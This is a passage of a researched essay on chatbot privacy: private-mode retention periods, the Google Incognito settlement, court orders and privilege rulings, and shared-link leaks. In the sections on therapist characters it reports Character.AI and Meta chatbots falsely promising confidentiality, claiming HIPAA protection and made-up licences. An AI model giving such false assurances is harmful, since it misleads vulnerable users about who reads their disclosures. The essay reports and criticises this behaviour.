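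This is a good reply to anyone who treats attachment as a delusion, and it means a label reading "This is A.I." doesn't correct anything these users believe. But people can know what a companion is and still be wrong about who controls it. The name, face and unbroken conversation suggest a relationship between two parties that will change only if one of them does. The company, a third party, can replace the model, rewrite the rules or sell the service while the user sees the same partner. Chiu and Foote's participants generally trusted the companion and were sceptical of the company, as though confiding in the companion did not mean telling the company. The user who liked Replika for being a bot also saw "no risk at all" of it telling anybody. It won't gossip to the user's friends, but the provider receives every message.

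The person who wrote about Rui had a better mental model than most, since Rui did depend on GPT-4o. But ChatGPT's interface had not conveyed that OpenAI could withdraw the model without warning. Knowing this would not prevent grief. In February 2026, #keep4o posts reached their highest level even though users had two weeks' notice. But it could change what people do before a model is withdrawn, such as whether they save a copy of their conversations or pay $299.99 for a lifetime subscription.

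## Temporary, incognito and deleted chats

Companion users who dread losing a shared past may still have questions they don't want any chatbot to keep. They can turn on a private mode before typing or delete the chat afterwards. Either way, the text disappears from the screen, but the provider's copy follows a different schedule. Because users can see only the screen, it is natural for them to conclude that the text is gone.

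*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), by the law professor Christakis, compares what the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek publish about how they handle chats. Private modes have spread quickly among these companies, but they generally still let the provider keep a conversation for a short time to run the service and investigate abuse. Christakis studied documents and screens, not the companies' servers. The retention periods given here are also the companies' own statements, which outsiders cannot easily check.

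### What each private mode hides

OpenAI and Google call their private mode a temporary chat. Anthropic calls its version an incognito chat and marks it with a ghost icon, a black border and a label. The table combines OpenAI's documentation with Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* and Google's *Use Gemini Apps*, as of late 2026.

| | ChatGPT temporary chat | Claude incognito chat | Gemini temporary chat |
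|---|---|---|---|
| User's history | Stays out unless the user saves the chat | Stays out, and the user cannot save it | Stays out, and the user cannot reopen it |
| Existing memories | Reads them if the user chooses "Personalized" | Does not read them, but does read profile preferences and custom styles | Gives no personalised responses |
| New memories | None unless the user saves the chat | None | None |
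| Training | None unless the user saves the chat and their settings allow it | None | None |
| Provider's copy | Up to 30 days | 30 days, or longer under some Enterprise settings or after a safety flag | 72 hours as a rule |

These modes improve privacy by keeping chats out of training, since the companies train on ordinary consumer chats unless the user opts out. Users can correctly take the icon to mean that a chat leaves less behind, but in all three products they would be wrong to assume that nobody keeps a copy.

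ChatGPT's temporary chat has also become harder to interpret. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT* (2026) describes the older version as the mode in which ChatGPT had no information about the user. Since 27 August 2026, users have been able to give temporary chats access to their memories, custom instructions and plugins. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* listed the non-personalised version as the default at launch. OpenAI's current help page says users can turn personalisation off before the conversation begins, so the current default is unclear. Users cannot change the setting after the first message, so they have to check the menu before they type.

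The nurse could therefore open a temporary chat to ask about sleeping pills and get an answer that mentions epilepsy. That might be the better answer medically, but someone who expected the chat to start without any information about them may think the mode has failed, although it has done the narrower job of saving nothing new. Even in a chat without personalisation, OpenAI may use limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations to help ChatGPT respond more safely.

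Once saved, a temporary chat becomes a regular chat and follows the account's settings, so a conversation that the nurse began outside memory and training can enter both after one tap. Anthropic avoids this problem by not letting users convert incognito chats. Claude still reads users' profile preferences in incognito mode, so if the nurse once typed "I have epilepsy, so keep sleep advice cautious" into those preferences, Claude receives that sentence.

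### After the window closes

If the nurse asks all three chatbots about epilepsy and night shifts at noon on 1 December and leaves each private chat five minutes later, the nurse loses access to the conversations immediately. Google's copy should be gone by 4 December, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's by 31 December.

For up to a month, then, the provider has text that the user can no longer see. If the advice was bad, the nurse has nothing to show a doctor or attach to a complaint. Anthropic warns users to save anything important before they close the chat, but someone who opened an incognito window to avoid leaving a record is unlikely to save a copy.

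Anthropic says it deletes incognito chats in its business products within 30 days unless it has flagged them as breaking its rules. Google stores temporary chats for 72 hours so that Gemini can respond and the chats survive a system failure. Its human reviewers may still read them to protect users and the public. If Google's three-year limit for reviewed chats also applies to these, it could keep some of them for up to three years.

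The word "incognito" also suggests that the user is unidentified, but Gemini's temporary chat works only for people who have signed in, and Google stores it with their account. Signed-out conversations are less closely tied to the user because Google doesn't associate them with an account, though it still processes details such as the IP address (a number that identifies an internet connection).

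The gap between what these labels suggest and how private the chats are is wider on work accounts, because the employer may be able to retrieve them. The owners of a Claude Team or Enterprise account can export the organisation's data, including incognito chats. Eligible companies with ChatGPT Enterprise can retrieve employees' temporary chats for 30 days through a compliance tool. If a nurse used an incognito chat on a hospital account to ask whether they could lose their job because of epilepsy, the hospital might be able to read the question, though most people would expect "incognito" to keep it from their employer.

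### What browsers taught people to expect

Web browsers had private windows long before chatbots did, and Google's Chrome calls its version Incognito. A browser's private mode does not keep browsing history, cookies (small files that websites leave on a computer) or temporary files after the session ends. This hides the session from the next person to use the computer, but not from the websites visited.

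*Your Secrets Are Safe* (Wu, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people understand private mode from browsers' own explanations of it. Each of 460 participants read one of 13 descriptions. Twelve were the real desktop and mobile texts of six browsers, with no browser named, and the researchers wrote the thirteenth as a control. The participants then predicted what would happen in twenty situations.

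The most common error was to think that the search company would not log searches made in private mode. According to Geeks are Sexy's *Private Browsing Mode Confuses Users* (2018), 56.3% of participants believed this. Science News Explores' *Incognito browsing is not as private as most people think* adds that participants were considering an imaginary user who had logged in to a Google account from the private window. About a quarter thought that private mode hid the device's IP address.

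The participants had just read an explanation, probably more carefully than people read the text on a new browser tab, so carelessness is unlikely to account for the result. But the percentages pool all participants, so they show only that the explanations failed to correct false beliefs, not that the explanations caused them.

Some browsers' wording is unlikely to have helped users understand private browsing. Science News' *Private web browsing doesn't mean no one is watching* quotes Opera's assurance that "your secrets are safe" and Firefox's invitation to "browse like no one's watching". The researcher Blase Ur and his colleagues advised browser makers to drop such sweeping promises. *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode* (2018), from University College London, reached a similar conclusion by interviewing users and asking them to help redesign the notices. Most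 participants had a wrong mental model of private browsing, and none of the three browser notices studied explained the mode's main purpose.

Neither study involved a chatbot. A browser maker usually cannot control what a website does with a visit, but a chatbot company runs both the private mode and the service that receives the messages. It can therefore promise more, and it does promise to leave the text out of training. People who understand browsers well may underrate a chatbot's private mode as a result, while people who share the majority's mistake about searches will overrate it.

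The nurse may also open a private browser window and sign in to ChatGPT there. The browser doesn't keep the visit in its history, but ChatGPT saves an ordinary chat to the account, where the nurse can find it the next morning on any device. The search question that most participants got wrong describes the same situation.

### The Google Incognito lawsuit

In 2020, Chrome users sued Google in a federal court in California, claiming it had secretly tracked people who thought they were browsing privately. The case covered millions of people who had used private browsing since June 2016.

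The two sides published a settlement on 1 April 2024. Google agreed to destroy billions of records, limit future data collection and, as Fortune (2024) reports, give more prominent privacy information when someone opens an Incognito window. Google paid the users no damages. Their lawyers estimated that the deletion and other changes were worth between $5 billion and $7.8 billion, according to Reuters' *Google to destroy browsing data to settle consumer privacy lawsuit* (2024).

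The judge still had to approve the terms at a hearing set for 30 July 2024, but Google began changing its notices before then. Users could still sue individually for money under the agreement. Winston & Strawn's *Google Agrees to Scrub Users' "Incognito" Browsing Data* (2024), a law firm's note from that May, reports that the users' lawyers had already filed claims for more than a thousand people in California's state courts.

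The settlement did not decide who was right, and Google called the case meritless throughout. A spokesperson told The Record that Google never associates data with users when they are in Incognito mode, and that the company was happy to delete old technical data it had never linked to an individual. That can be true even though Google held billions of records. The users objected to Google collecting the data at all, and Google replied that it had not linked the data to them. "Private" can mean that no data is collected or that the data is not linked to a person, and users cannot tell from the icon which meaning Google intends.

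Google could not use its defence for temporary Gemini chats, because it stores them with the user's account. However, it now publishes the 72-hour limit, so users can look it up.

### What deleting a chat removes

A deleted chat, like a private one, disappears from the user's view before it is erased from the company's servers. Google tells Gemini users to delete a past chat if they want Gemini to stop using it for personalisation. That would not be enough for ChatGPT or Claude, where a saved memory can remain after its chat is deleted.

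Gemini also deletes saved activity automatically, after 18 months by default. Users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or never. Even when the "Keep activity" setting is off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours.

Small actions can also lengthen retention. Anthropic keeps data connected with feedback, such as a click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, for five years. Rating a reply probably feels to users like less of a commitment than sending the message did. If users allow Anthropic to train on their chats, it may also keep those chats, without identifying details, for up to five years. Christakis notes that deleting a chat overrides this longer period.

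### The order to keep deleted chats

In 2025, a court order in effect stopped ChatGPT's delete button from erasing conversations for most users, though the button itself did not change. The New York Times and other plaintiffs were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted users' conversations preserved as possible evidence, and a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve them. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explained in June that this included chats users had deleted.

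The order covered people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and companies that used OpenAI's models in their own products. OpenAI called the demand sweeping and unnecessary, asked the magistrate judge to reconsider, and appealed to the district judge. At a hearing on 27 May, the court clarified that the order did not extend to ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI also listed its education product as unaffected.

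OpenAI's obligation ended on 26 September 2025. The company said in October that it no longer had to keep new conversations indefinitely, or any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. But the Times still wanted a set of data from April to September, and OpenAI continued to store it. The company kept this data apart from its other systems, limited access to a small, audited legal and security team, and said that it was not handing the data to the Times or the court at that time.

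If the nurse lived in Ohio and deleted the epilepsy chat in June 2025, a copy could therefore have remained after the order ended. The cue gap came from an order OpenAI did not want, and the company did not break its written policy, which already made an exception for legal obligations. Users who had read the policy would have known about this exception, but not that it now applied to nearly everyone.

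Some business customers were unaffected because they had zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI does not store what they send or what the model replies, so there was no copy for a court to preserve. This shows that a provider can answer messages without keeping them, so keeping a consumer's temporary chat for 30 days is a policy choice rather than a technical necessity. A serious reason for that choice is that a mode that leaves no record would also suit someone who wanted help with a fraud or an attack.

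A court can only order a company to keep data it still has, so a longer delay before erasure exposes more old chats. The stored data probably reaches back to April because chats from that month were still waiting for erasure when the order arrived. A similar order against a service that erased its copies after 72 hours would cover about three days of old chats instead of a month, although every chat after the order would be just as exposed. Christakis proposes a stricter "sealed mode" for sensitive topics, with tight limits on retention.

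### A chatbot that claims it will forget

A private mode relies on an icon and a label, but a chatbot can also say in conversation that it will forget. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel tested the effect of this in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, paying 127 US adults to talk to a chatbot twice, about a day apart.

The chatbot told 63 people that it was a friendly stranger that would not remember them, and that this would help it stay free of judgement. It told the other 64 that it was a companion that would remember and get to know them, and their second session showed the first conversation above the new one. Both chatbots asked the same questions, which covered loneliness and broken relationships in one session and hobbies in the other, in random order. The conversations typically lasted about three minutes.

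Participants rated how comfortable they felt about disclosing personal things, on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the averages for the session on loneliness:

| When the loneliness questions came | Forgetful stranger | Remembering companion |
|---|---|---|
| First session | 5.92 | 5.20 |
| Second session | 6.04 | 5.87 |

The stranger had a statistically significant advantage only when the emotional topic came first. The researchers compare this with confiding in strangers on trains, whom people will never see again. When the hobbies came first, participants could get used to the companion before the harder questions, and some said this helped.

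The explanation is sensible, but the evidence that order matters is weak. Each average in the table comes from only about 32 people. The stranger's advantage was 0.72 points in one order and 0.17 in the other, and a gap that large between the orders would arise by chance about one time in five. Across both topics and both sessions, comfort did not differ significantly between the chatbots (5.93 against 5.65). A safer conclusion is that the promise to forget may make people somewhat more comfortable with sensitive subjects, at least at a first meeting.

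The study also found no clear evidence that greater comfort led to more disclosure. Participants rated their own honesty almost identically, at 6.58 with the stranger and 6.45 with the companion, though scores so near the top of the scale leave little room for a difference. They wrote an average of 84 words to the stranger and 71 to the companion. That gap was not statistically significant either, but a study of this size would more often than not miss a real effect that small. The researchers did not measure how personal the messages were. Without a neutral chatbot for comparison, they also could not tell whether the stranger put people at ease or the companion put them off. Some people who met the companion found the early questions about loneliness intrusive.

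Forgetting also had a drawback. When hobbies came first, people wanted to keep talking to the companion more than to the stranger, by about one point on the same scale in both sessions. A company that wants customers to return therefore has a reason to prefer a chatbot that remembers.

Several participants said they were open because they thought their words would not be remembered or saved. One wrote, "It wouldn't remember anything so I YOLO'd and shared personal info". Another was happy to be honest because "my thoughts were not collected and saved". However, the researchers logged every message in both groups to fix technical faults and count words, though they did not inspect what people had written.

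The chatbot had said only that it would not remember, and in the second session it did not refer to the first, but participants took this to mean that nobody would have a copy of the conversation. ChatGPT's temporary chat can likewise lead users to assume that if a chatbot doesn't remember a conversation, the company doesn't store it. The researchers compare their "stranger" chatbot to temporary chat.

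The promise also changed what people expected to talk about. One participant, told that the chatbot wouldn't save the conversation, was surprised to get broad questions about hobbies and "nothing that I would consider a secret". Such a promise may reassure someone who has already decided to confide, but it can also suggest to others that the chat is meant for secrets.

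## Chatbots that say a conversation is confidential

Researchers designed the "stranger" chatbot to promise that it would forget. A language model can also generate a promise of secrecy that nobody wrote for it. If the nurse asks a therapist character on a companion app, "Will you tell anyone?", it will probably reply warmly that it won't, and the company will keep a copy of the exchange.

### Why a model promises secrecy

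In human writing, therapists promise confidentiality to new patients, lawyers promise it to new clients, and friends swear to keep secrets. A model that has learned to continue such text tends to answer a question about secrecy as a person in one of those roles would. But the model controls no copy of the conversation, whereas a therapist controls the notes and may lose a licence by disclosing them. The model also has little to base an accurate answer on unless the company puts its retention rules into the context window.

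Giving a chatbot a professional role makes it more likely to promise confidentiality, because it imitates the words of people in that profession. Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), a complaint to American regulators, explains that the creator of a Character.AI character fills in a name, tagline, description, greeting, voice and tags, and the company's model writes the replies. A character called "Therapist" can therefore promise confidentiality even if its creator never thought about it.

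Some chatbots' promises of confidentiality show signs of imitating clinicians. When asked about privacy, one psychiatrist character on Character.AI described setting its notebook aside and promised that the discussion would stay "within these walls". It made an exception for a risk of harm, as a real psychiatrist might. Another character made an exception for subpoenas. These details come from clinical practice and do not describe how Character.AI stores messages.

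There is weaker evidence that the role itself causes the promise of confidentiality. For contrast, the Consumer Federation of America attached to its complaint a transcript in which ChatGPT claimed neither a psychiatric licence nor confidentiality. But this is only one transcript, and ChatGPT differs from Character.AI in its model and training as well as its role. A better test would ask one model the same question with and without the role.

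The complaint also describes a "Trauma therapist" character that the groups behind it created and described as unlicensed. When a tester asked about its licence, the character claimed to have one in North Carolina and gave the number 5255. The state licensing board's search tool listed nobody with that number. The tester had invited the false answer by saying they were glad the character was licensed, but the answer still contradicted the character's description. The same reasoning applies to lawyer characters, but the groups tested only mental-health ones.

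### Five therapist characters

Hengesbach and Winters asked each of their five Character.AI characters, "Are you going to share what I'm telling you?" All five said no, and none mentioned the company that runs the service. One promised that everything would stay "just between you and me". Three said they would share nothing without the user's permission, and the psychiatrist character added an exception for a risk of harm.

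Character.AI's terms and privacy policy let it distribute, commercialise and otherwise use whatever users submit. The company collects chats, users' birth dates and general location, and voice data from people who use its talk features. Hengesbach and Winters found no way to opt out of having chats used for training. Users who hear "not without your permission" would expect the company to ask them first, but under these terms they gave permission when they signed up. The prospective buyer of Character.AI wants to obtain the chats without asking users again.

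Some of the promises may be true in a narrow sense. A character cannot phone the user's employer, so "I won't share anything" is fairly accurate about the character. But the user is likely to take "I" to mean everyone at the other end of the conversation, including the company.

Five characters are a small sample, and the researchers chose them deliberately. They searched for "therapy", "therapist" and "psychiatrist" and picked the four most-used general therapists and the most popular general psychiatrist. Even if these had been random draws from all such characters, five out of five would still be compatible with a true rate as low as about 55%. The five were also not independent, because all ran on the site's default model. Each gave only one answer, which might have been different on another day. Choosing popular characters does make sense for judging what users meet in practice. By mid-January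 2026 the five had logged 18.6 million interactions between them, though this is not a count of users.

The site permanently warns users to treat everything a character says as fiction. A careful reader could infer from this that a character's promise of secrecy is unreliable, but not who can read the chat. Other text on the site conflicts with the warning. One character's "About" section called it a licensed therapist, and another's claimed it was trained in diagnosis. Hengesbach and Winters did not test how users interpreted this mix of messages.

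### The complaint about Character.AI and Meta

On 10 June 2025, Consumer Federation of America and 21 other groups sent a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission and to the attorneys general and mental-health licensing boards of every state. They asked for an investigation into Character.AI and into Meta's AI Studio, where users create characters that others can talk to on Instagram. The groups supported their allegations with transcripts and screenshots.

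A tester tried a "Therapist" chatbot on Character.AI that had 46 million interactions. It claimed to have worked in therapy since 1999 and to hold two professional qualifications. It also said that anything the user shared was confidential unless a legal process required otherwise. When the tester asked for a licence number, the chatbot replied that its code of ethics forbade giving one.

Meta's character "therapyy" described the conversation as "Protected by law (HIPAA compliant)", referring to the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, the American law that protects medical records. The character also claimed licences in Washington DC, New York and Maryland, where the tester had lived or spent time, and then in 33 other jurisdictions. It offered a "secure link" to verify them, but the page did not exist.

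The claim was more believable because conversations with Meta's characters appear among a user's Instagram messages, next to those from friends and relatives. A short notice discloses that AI generates the messages, but it scrolls off the screen after the first few. Meta's privacy policy lets the company use the data it collects for advertising and product development and share it with third parties.

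The groups call the promises deceptive, which legally depends largely on whether they would mislead a reasonable consumer. They also argue that both companies could easily stop the promises, noting that Character.AI already blocks some characters, such as Superman. Blocking individual therapist characters might not achieve much. The most-used character tested in January 2026 had 7.3 million interactions, so the one with 46 million had probably disappeared or changed its name by then. The remaining characters made the same promise, as one would expect if it comes from the model.

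### Users who think the law protects them

Some people believe the law protects their chatbot conversations, though no chatbot has told them so. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi and three colleagues interviewed 21 American adults in August and September 2024. All used general chatbots for mental-health support at least once a month. Seven thought HIPAA or similar rules covered their conversations. HIPAA applies only to certain health-care providers and their business partners, and most chatbot companies are neither.

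One participant reasoned that a chatbot with so much research in its database would also have access to "the same procedures and laws". Another had always signed confidentiality papers with her therapists and assumed that the terms she had clicked to accept for ChatGPT contained something equivalent. The "agree" button was an interface cue that reminded her of a document that protects patients, but the terms she accepted gave her no such protection.

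Both of them used ChatGPT, which made no claim of confidentiality in the complaint's transcript, so stopping chatbots from making false promises would leave beliefs like theirs in place. The sample is too small to show how common the belief is. Even if the 21 participants had been a random sample of people who use chatbots this way, a result of seven would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 57%. The researchers recruited them through an online research platform, which probably favours younger and more technically confident people, so the belief may be more common among everyone else.

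Few participants were likely to discover the mistake on their own. Thirteen said they never read privacy policies, and 17 had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used what they typed. Yet 13 worried about employers, insurers or other outsiders seeing their chats, including at least five of those who said they never read the policies.

Correcting the belief might not change what people share. The woman who trusted the "agree" button also said that what mattered was helping herself right now, and she was one of seven people who took no precautions for that reason. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) make a broader argument on this point in *Engagement-Optimized Care*. Over six months they interviewed 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support, and eight of them also kept a diary for four weeks. Many turned to chatbots because therapy cost too much or had long waiting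 lists.

Participants told chatbots things they would not tell another person, partly because the conversation felt private. One described "a feeling of complete lack of judgment or recourse". Others knew that companies kept their data, and one reasoned that if the company was going to use it anyway, she might as well get something in return. People who knew more about data practices were not reliably more worried or more careful. Those who did try to protect themselves could do little beyond choosing a different company or using a temporary chat.

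Vecchione and colleagues conclude that disclosure rules will do little because users lack alternatives more than they lack information. But their sample was small, and volunteers may think about their habits more than most users do, which would make ignorance look rarer than it is. Kwesi's interviews suggest that ignorance is also common. Someone who can't afford a therapist and believes that HIPAA covers ChatGPT lacks both alternatives and information, and an accurate notice would at least let them leave out their name or employer.

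### What the law protects

The law backs a therapist's or lawyer's promise of secrecy in two ways. A duty of confidentiality forbids the professional to reveal what the client said, and a privilege lets the client keep those communications from being used as evidence in court. Both depend on the professional relationship, so they don't cover the same words typed into a chatbot.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on Theo Von's podcast in July 2025 that people tell ChatGPT the most personal things in their lives, but that those conversations do not yet have the legal privilege that conversations with a therapist, doctor or lawyer have. He said OpenAI could have to produce them in a lawsuit, and that he thought people should have the same privacy with an AI as with a therapist.

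TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that The Washington Post found chatbot conversations cited as evidence in 12 public court cases over two years. The number is probably higher, since much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public.

In one case, a teenager sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their platforms had harmed his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In one message, he had asked the chatbot to explain his father's remark about a possible million-dollar settlement. According to a lawyer quoted in the article, the messages did not affect the outcome. If the hospital dismissed the nurse over the epilepsy and the nurse sued, the hospital's lawyers could likewise ask for the chats about the illness and the night shifts.

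In a Florida case, OpenAI contacted the FBI on its own initiative after a user repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend, and local police found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years' probation. OpenAI says it may alert the police when its reviewers see an imminent and credible risk to others. The psychiatrist character made a similar exception, but a user who has been told only "just between you and me" has no reason to think that reviewers exist.

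Governments rarely get chats directly from OpenAI. The company disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier but about one for every ten million weekly users. Police often get conversations in other ways, such as by searching a phone, so that figure understates how often authorities obtain chats.

Chats may be disclosed without the user having any part in the decision. After the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, victims, families and the provincial government sued OpenAI. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* (2026) and The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) report that a California judge has ordered the publication of the shooter's chats over the company's objections. The public interest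 in those logs is unusually strong, so the order is weak evidence of how a court would treat an ordinary user's logs.

### United States v. Heppner

In February 2026 a federal court in New York had to decide whether privilege protects chats with a public AI system, a question the judge believed no American court had answered. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to work out a defence strategy after learning he was the target of an investigation. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording those conversations, so it made no difference how long Anthropic kept its own copies.

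In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) held that the government could read the documents. He found that they failed at least two of the three requirements for attorney-client privilege. The last column of the table applies the same requirements to a situation the court did not have to consider, in which a chatbot had promised the user secrecy.

| Requirement | Heppner's chats | Would a promise of secrecy help? |
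|---|---|---|
| The communication is between client and lawyer | Claude is not a lawyer | No |
| The client meant it to be confidential, and it was | Anthropic's privacy policy allowed training on chats and disclosure to third parties | It would support the client's intention, but the company would still hold the text |
| Its purpose was to get legal advice | Heppner used Claude on his own initiative, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice | Perhaps, if the chatbot also posed as a lawyer |

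The first requirement was enough to decide the matter, so even a user whom a chatbot had thoroughly misled would probably lose. On the second, Rakoff found that the privacy policy users accept left Heppner with no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. Most of the people Kwesi's team interviewed had never read such a policy. OpenAI has similarly relied on its terms to defend itself. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes the company's claim that a user who sued had consented to terms under which her prompts "may be disclosed to third parties".

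Heppner's lawyers argued that some of what he typed into Claude had come from them. Rakoff ruled that even if that information had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. Sending the chats to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff accepted that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, as an outside expert sometimes does.

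Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff rejected this too, because the lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor asked for them.

### Courts that protected chats

Rakoff announced the decision on 10 February and published the reasons a week later. Also on 10 February, a federal court in Michigan reached what NAAG (2026), the association of state attorneys general, describes as the opposite conclusion. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a plaintiff without a lawyer had used ChatGPT in connection with the lawsuit and kept work product protection. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* explains that the court regarded AI platforms as "tools, not persons", so giving material to one did not amount to giving it to an opponent.

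Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026) describes a third decision, *Morgan v. V2X*, that took the same view of AI tools. The Israeli business newspaper Globes (2026) reports that a Texas court also found that privilege covered a party's use of ChatGPT in a commercial dispute.

The Michigan and New York rulings conflict less than they seem to. Sharing a document with almost any outsider can end attorney-client privilege, while work product usually loses its protection only if it reaches an opponent. Rakoff's objection that no lawyer had asked for the documents also fits poorly when people represent themselves, because they do the work a lawyer would otherwise do. The rulings do disagree about whether typing something into a chatbot counts as telling somebody.

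Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call Rakoff's ruling flawed and ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would keep the privilege. The question is a fair challenge to the part of the ruling about confidentiality, because someone who pastes a lawyer's letter into a consumer chatbot for translation has shared it with the provider just as Heppner shared his notes. NDNY-FCBA's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, from a New York bar association, defends the result by arguing that a chatbot is a partner in conversation, which describes Heppner's use of Claude better than it describes translation.

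Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists situations the ruling left open, including chatbots that are not available to the public, providers with different privacy policies, and clients who use AI because their lawyers told them to. Until higher courts settle these points, it is safest for people with a lawyer to ask the lawyer before typing anything about their case into a chatbot.

The work product doctrine does not protect what people confide to a therapist character, because it covers preparation for a lawsuit, not messages about loneliness or a new diagnosis. Rakoff also endorses the view that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship". On that view, a user cannot have such a relationship with a chatbot, even if it feels like one.

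## Shared links, trackers and other unseen readers

Prosecutors got Heppner's chats by searching his home. Most outsiders get chats, or parts of them, much more easily. A user may share a link, a tracking program on the page may report the conversation's title, or the company may have staff read the conversation. The chat window gives little sign of this. It shows the user's messages and the chatbot's, much as a phone shows texts between two friends.

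### What a share button creates

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users share a conversation by putting it on a web page and giving them a link to pass on. Nobody is likely to guess the link, but anyone who has it can open the page. People may expect sharing to work like forwarding an email, which sends a copy to chosen recipients.

A search engine finds such pages with a crawler, a program that follows links from pages it already knows. A crawler will probably never come across the address if the nurse only texts it to a friend, but if the friend posts it on a public forum, a crawler can follow it and the search engine may list the page. The chatbot company can prevent this with standard settings that ask search engines to leave a page out, and Google says it obeys them. "Anyone with the link" describes who can open a shared chat but not how people might find it.

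### Chats that turned up in public

Meta's AI app, launched in April 2025, had a public feed called Discover where users could post their chats. By June, journalists were finding medical and legal questions there, some under real names, from users who seemed not to know they had published them. Meta replied that chats stayed private unless users chose to post them, and added a warning that appeared before they posted. The posts alone don't show how many were accidental, since some people ask medical questions in public on purpose.

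At the end of July 2025, Fast Company reported that Google's results included nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations. The sharing window had a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with smaller text about web searches underneath. OpenAI removed the option within about a day, called it a short-lived experiment and said it was working to remove the pages from search results.

Far more than 4,500 chats were public. For *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected addresses of shared chats from search engines and web archives that August. They found 102,683 for ChatGPT, 18,493 for Gemini and 2,785 for Microsoft's Copilot, and most still opened. The same month, Forbes reported that Google had listed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. xAI had not told users that Grok's share button made the pages available to search engines. *User Privacy and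 Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amazon's Nova did something similar but removed the user's name. Removing the name offers little protection if the chat contains a CV.

TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up* reports that in July 2026 Reddit users showed how to find shared Claude chats through a search engine. At least 200 appeared in results on Google, Bing, Brave and DuckDuckGo. Some contained CVs with contact details, and others covered health or unpublished work. Anthropic blocked search engines from listing the pages, but by then people had saved and circulated many of the conversations.

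Nobody broke into a company's systems in any of these cases. Meta's feed and ChatGPT's box worked as intended, and the fault lay mainly in the wording. Users could easily read "discoverable" to mean that friends could find a chat inside ChatGPT. In the Claude case, the wording was also vague. "Anyone with the link" described access accurately, but Anthropic had not yet used the settings that keep pages out of search results.

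Anthropic's defence was that the links were "not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves". This is probably true of how the crawlers reached them. But users who posted a link for the members of one forum had not decided to let anyone who searched for their name find the chat, and the share window did not clearly warn them that this could happen.

Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues found in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* that some services put no access controls on a conversation's own web address, a technical fault that rewording a share button would not fix. Anyone who obtained the address could read the chat.

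### What people had shared

Mollaeefar and colleagues analysed 100,342 of the chats they collected. They removed the chatbots' replies, masked obvious identifiers such as email addresses, and used an open-weight model to look for private details in what users had typed. It found some in 8,131 chats, or 8.1%. About three-quarters of the 9,623 details were low-risk, such as a place name that would not identify anyone on its own. Another 1,984 were high-risk and 247 were critical. The critical details included passwords, health records of identifiable people and information about children.

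The 8.1% is a rough figure. Three privacy experts checked 200 chats by hand and found private details in 100 of them, 31 of which the model had missed. The model often overlooked jobs and employers but flagged locations about twice as often as the experts did. Since locations were the largest category, at 39% of the details, the study probably overstates how many people revealed their location and understates how many revealed their job or employer.

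The researchers expect chats that people never shared to contain more private information, and their health figures fit this. Only 327 of the details concerned health, so at most 0.3% of the shared chats contained any. Zaman and Hoque, who defined health data more broadly, found it in about a fifth of donated chats. The broader definition explains some of the difference, but people probably also hold back their most personal conversations when they decide what to share.

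Private details appeared in 20% of the 2,036 longest chats, about two and a half times the overall rate. This alone doesn't show that people grow careless, because a long chat has more messages in which something private could appear. Better evidence is that 60% of the details were in the last quarter of the user's messages. Users may have relaxed by then, or they may have needed to give specifics only after explaining the problem, for instance by pasting in a whole letter for the chatbot to correct. The researchers accept that their data can't separate these explanations.

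Someone who shares a chat because its opening was useful may forget what came later. The share button publishes the whole conversation, and checking a long one means scrolling back through all of it.

### Trackers on the chat page

A user who never presses the share button may still have readers. Many websites include trackers, which are programs from other companies that measure visits or show whether an advertisement led to a sale. A tracker typically sends its owner the page's title and address, along with a cookie that identifies the browser. On a news site, the title is the headline of an article that thousands of people have opened.

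A chatbot's page title is usually a summary of what the user asked. If the nurse asks about epilepsy and night shifts, the software might name the chat "Epilepsy and Night Shift Work" and show that name in the browser tab and the history list. When the nurse switches to another chat and back, the tracker counts a page view and reports the title. The nurse didn't write the title and may never have thought of it as information about anybody.

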